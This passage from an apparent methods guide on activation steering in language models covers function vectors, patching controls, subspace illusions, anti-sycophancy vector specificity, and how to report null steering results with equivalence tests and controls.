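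In Llama, only the right function vector worked, so its direction clearly mattered. In Qwen, a function vector for another task worked slightly better than the right one. A researcher who compared Qwen's vector only with random vectors would have credited the effect to the wrong cause.

The weak effect at natural length doesn't prove that the model never uses the direction. Replacing the activation at the chosen layer with the real one from the correct prompt also had almost no effect (1% in Qwen and −2% in Llama), so the information the model needed may have been at other tokens or in later layers. This replacement is a useful test because if even the real activation has no effect at a site, the failure of a natural-length push there doesn't show whether the model uses the direction.

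Shih and colleagues also added vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vectors into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, across four tasks, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector very late, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. By then, comparison vectors of the same length had also begun to affect the answer. The model therefore seemed to need the added vector to remain present through most of its layers, although the test doesn't show how later layers used it.

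Another experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence that a model uses the information in its activations. The researchers trained a model to track a changing state and write it down after each move. They then edited the activation to reverse one part of the state but left the written text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When the researchers changed the move, the result changed to match, which wouldn't have happened if the edit had merely favored one answer.

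Edits of ordinary size can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion in which an edit activates a normally dormant pathway. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on a property, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output but is always zero. The activations are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Swapping their components along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). This changes the output because the second coordinate is no longer zero, even though the model never uses that coordinate to represent the property. The swapped component has a normal value, but the resulting activation never occurs naturally.

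A narrow test can also make a vector look more specific than it is. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on questions where the user was wrong and on matching questions where the user was right. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the vectors raised the score for correcting a mistaken user. In three of the four, they also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests the models had become more likely to disagree with users whether or not they were right.

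The size of a vector's effect on behavior isn't a good guide to what the vector represents. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026) tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behavior, yet they were nearly at right angles to the sparse autoencoder features for their concepts. The autoencoder may have missed the relevant features, but the result is still a reason not to treat successful steering as proof that a vector matches the model's own representation.

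### What to report with a null result

Readers can learn very little from a statement such as "steering along this direction had no effect." They need the full range of η tested and the value at which the text began to break down, as well as the layers, tokens and norms that any steering result should include.

A report should describe the outcome in as much detail as the intervention. It should give the change in the target's logit and the KL divergence as well as the behavior, and the number of answers the researcher discarded at each strength. It should also give the difference in behavior between natural texts with and without the property. If that difference is small, the task may explain the null result, rather than the direction.

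Researchers should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter. They can then test for equivalence by checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that limit on both sides of zero. For example, if only effects larger than 5 points in either direction matter, an interval from −1 to +2 points is evidence that any effect is too small to matter. An interval from −8 to +9 points is inconclusive, even though it also includes zero.

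A report should include a positive control at the same layer and strengths, and control directions of equal length and equal off-target KL. If the null result comes from an ablation, the report should also give the size of the deleted component and the accuracy of a refitted probe. A good summary might read: "At layers 12 to 20, with η from −0.4 to 0.4 at every generated token, the target's probability changed by less than 2 points, while a refusal vector in the same setup changed refusals by 30 points." Such a result leaves open whether the model uses the property elsewhere or in another form, but other researchers can see which settings they needn't repeat.
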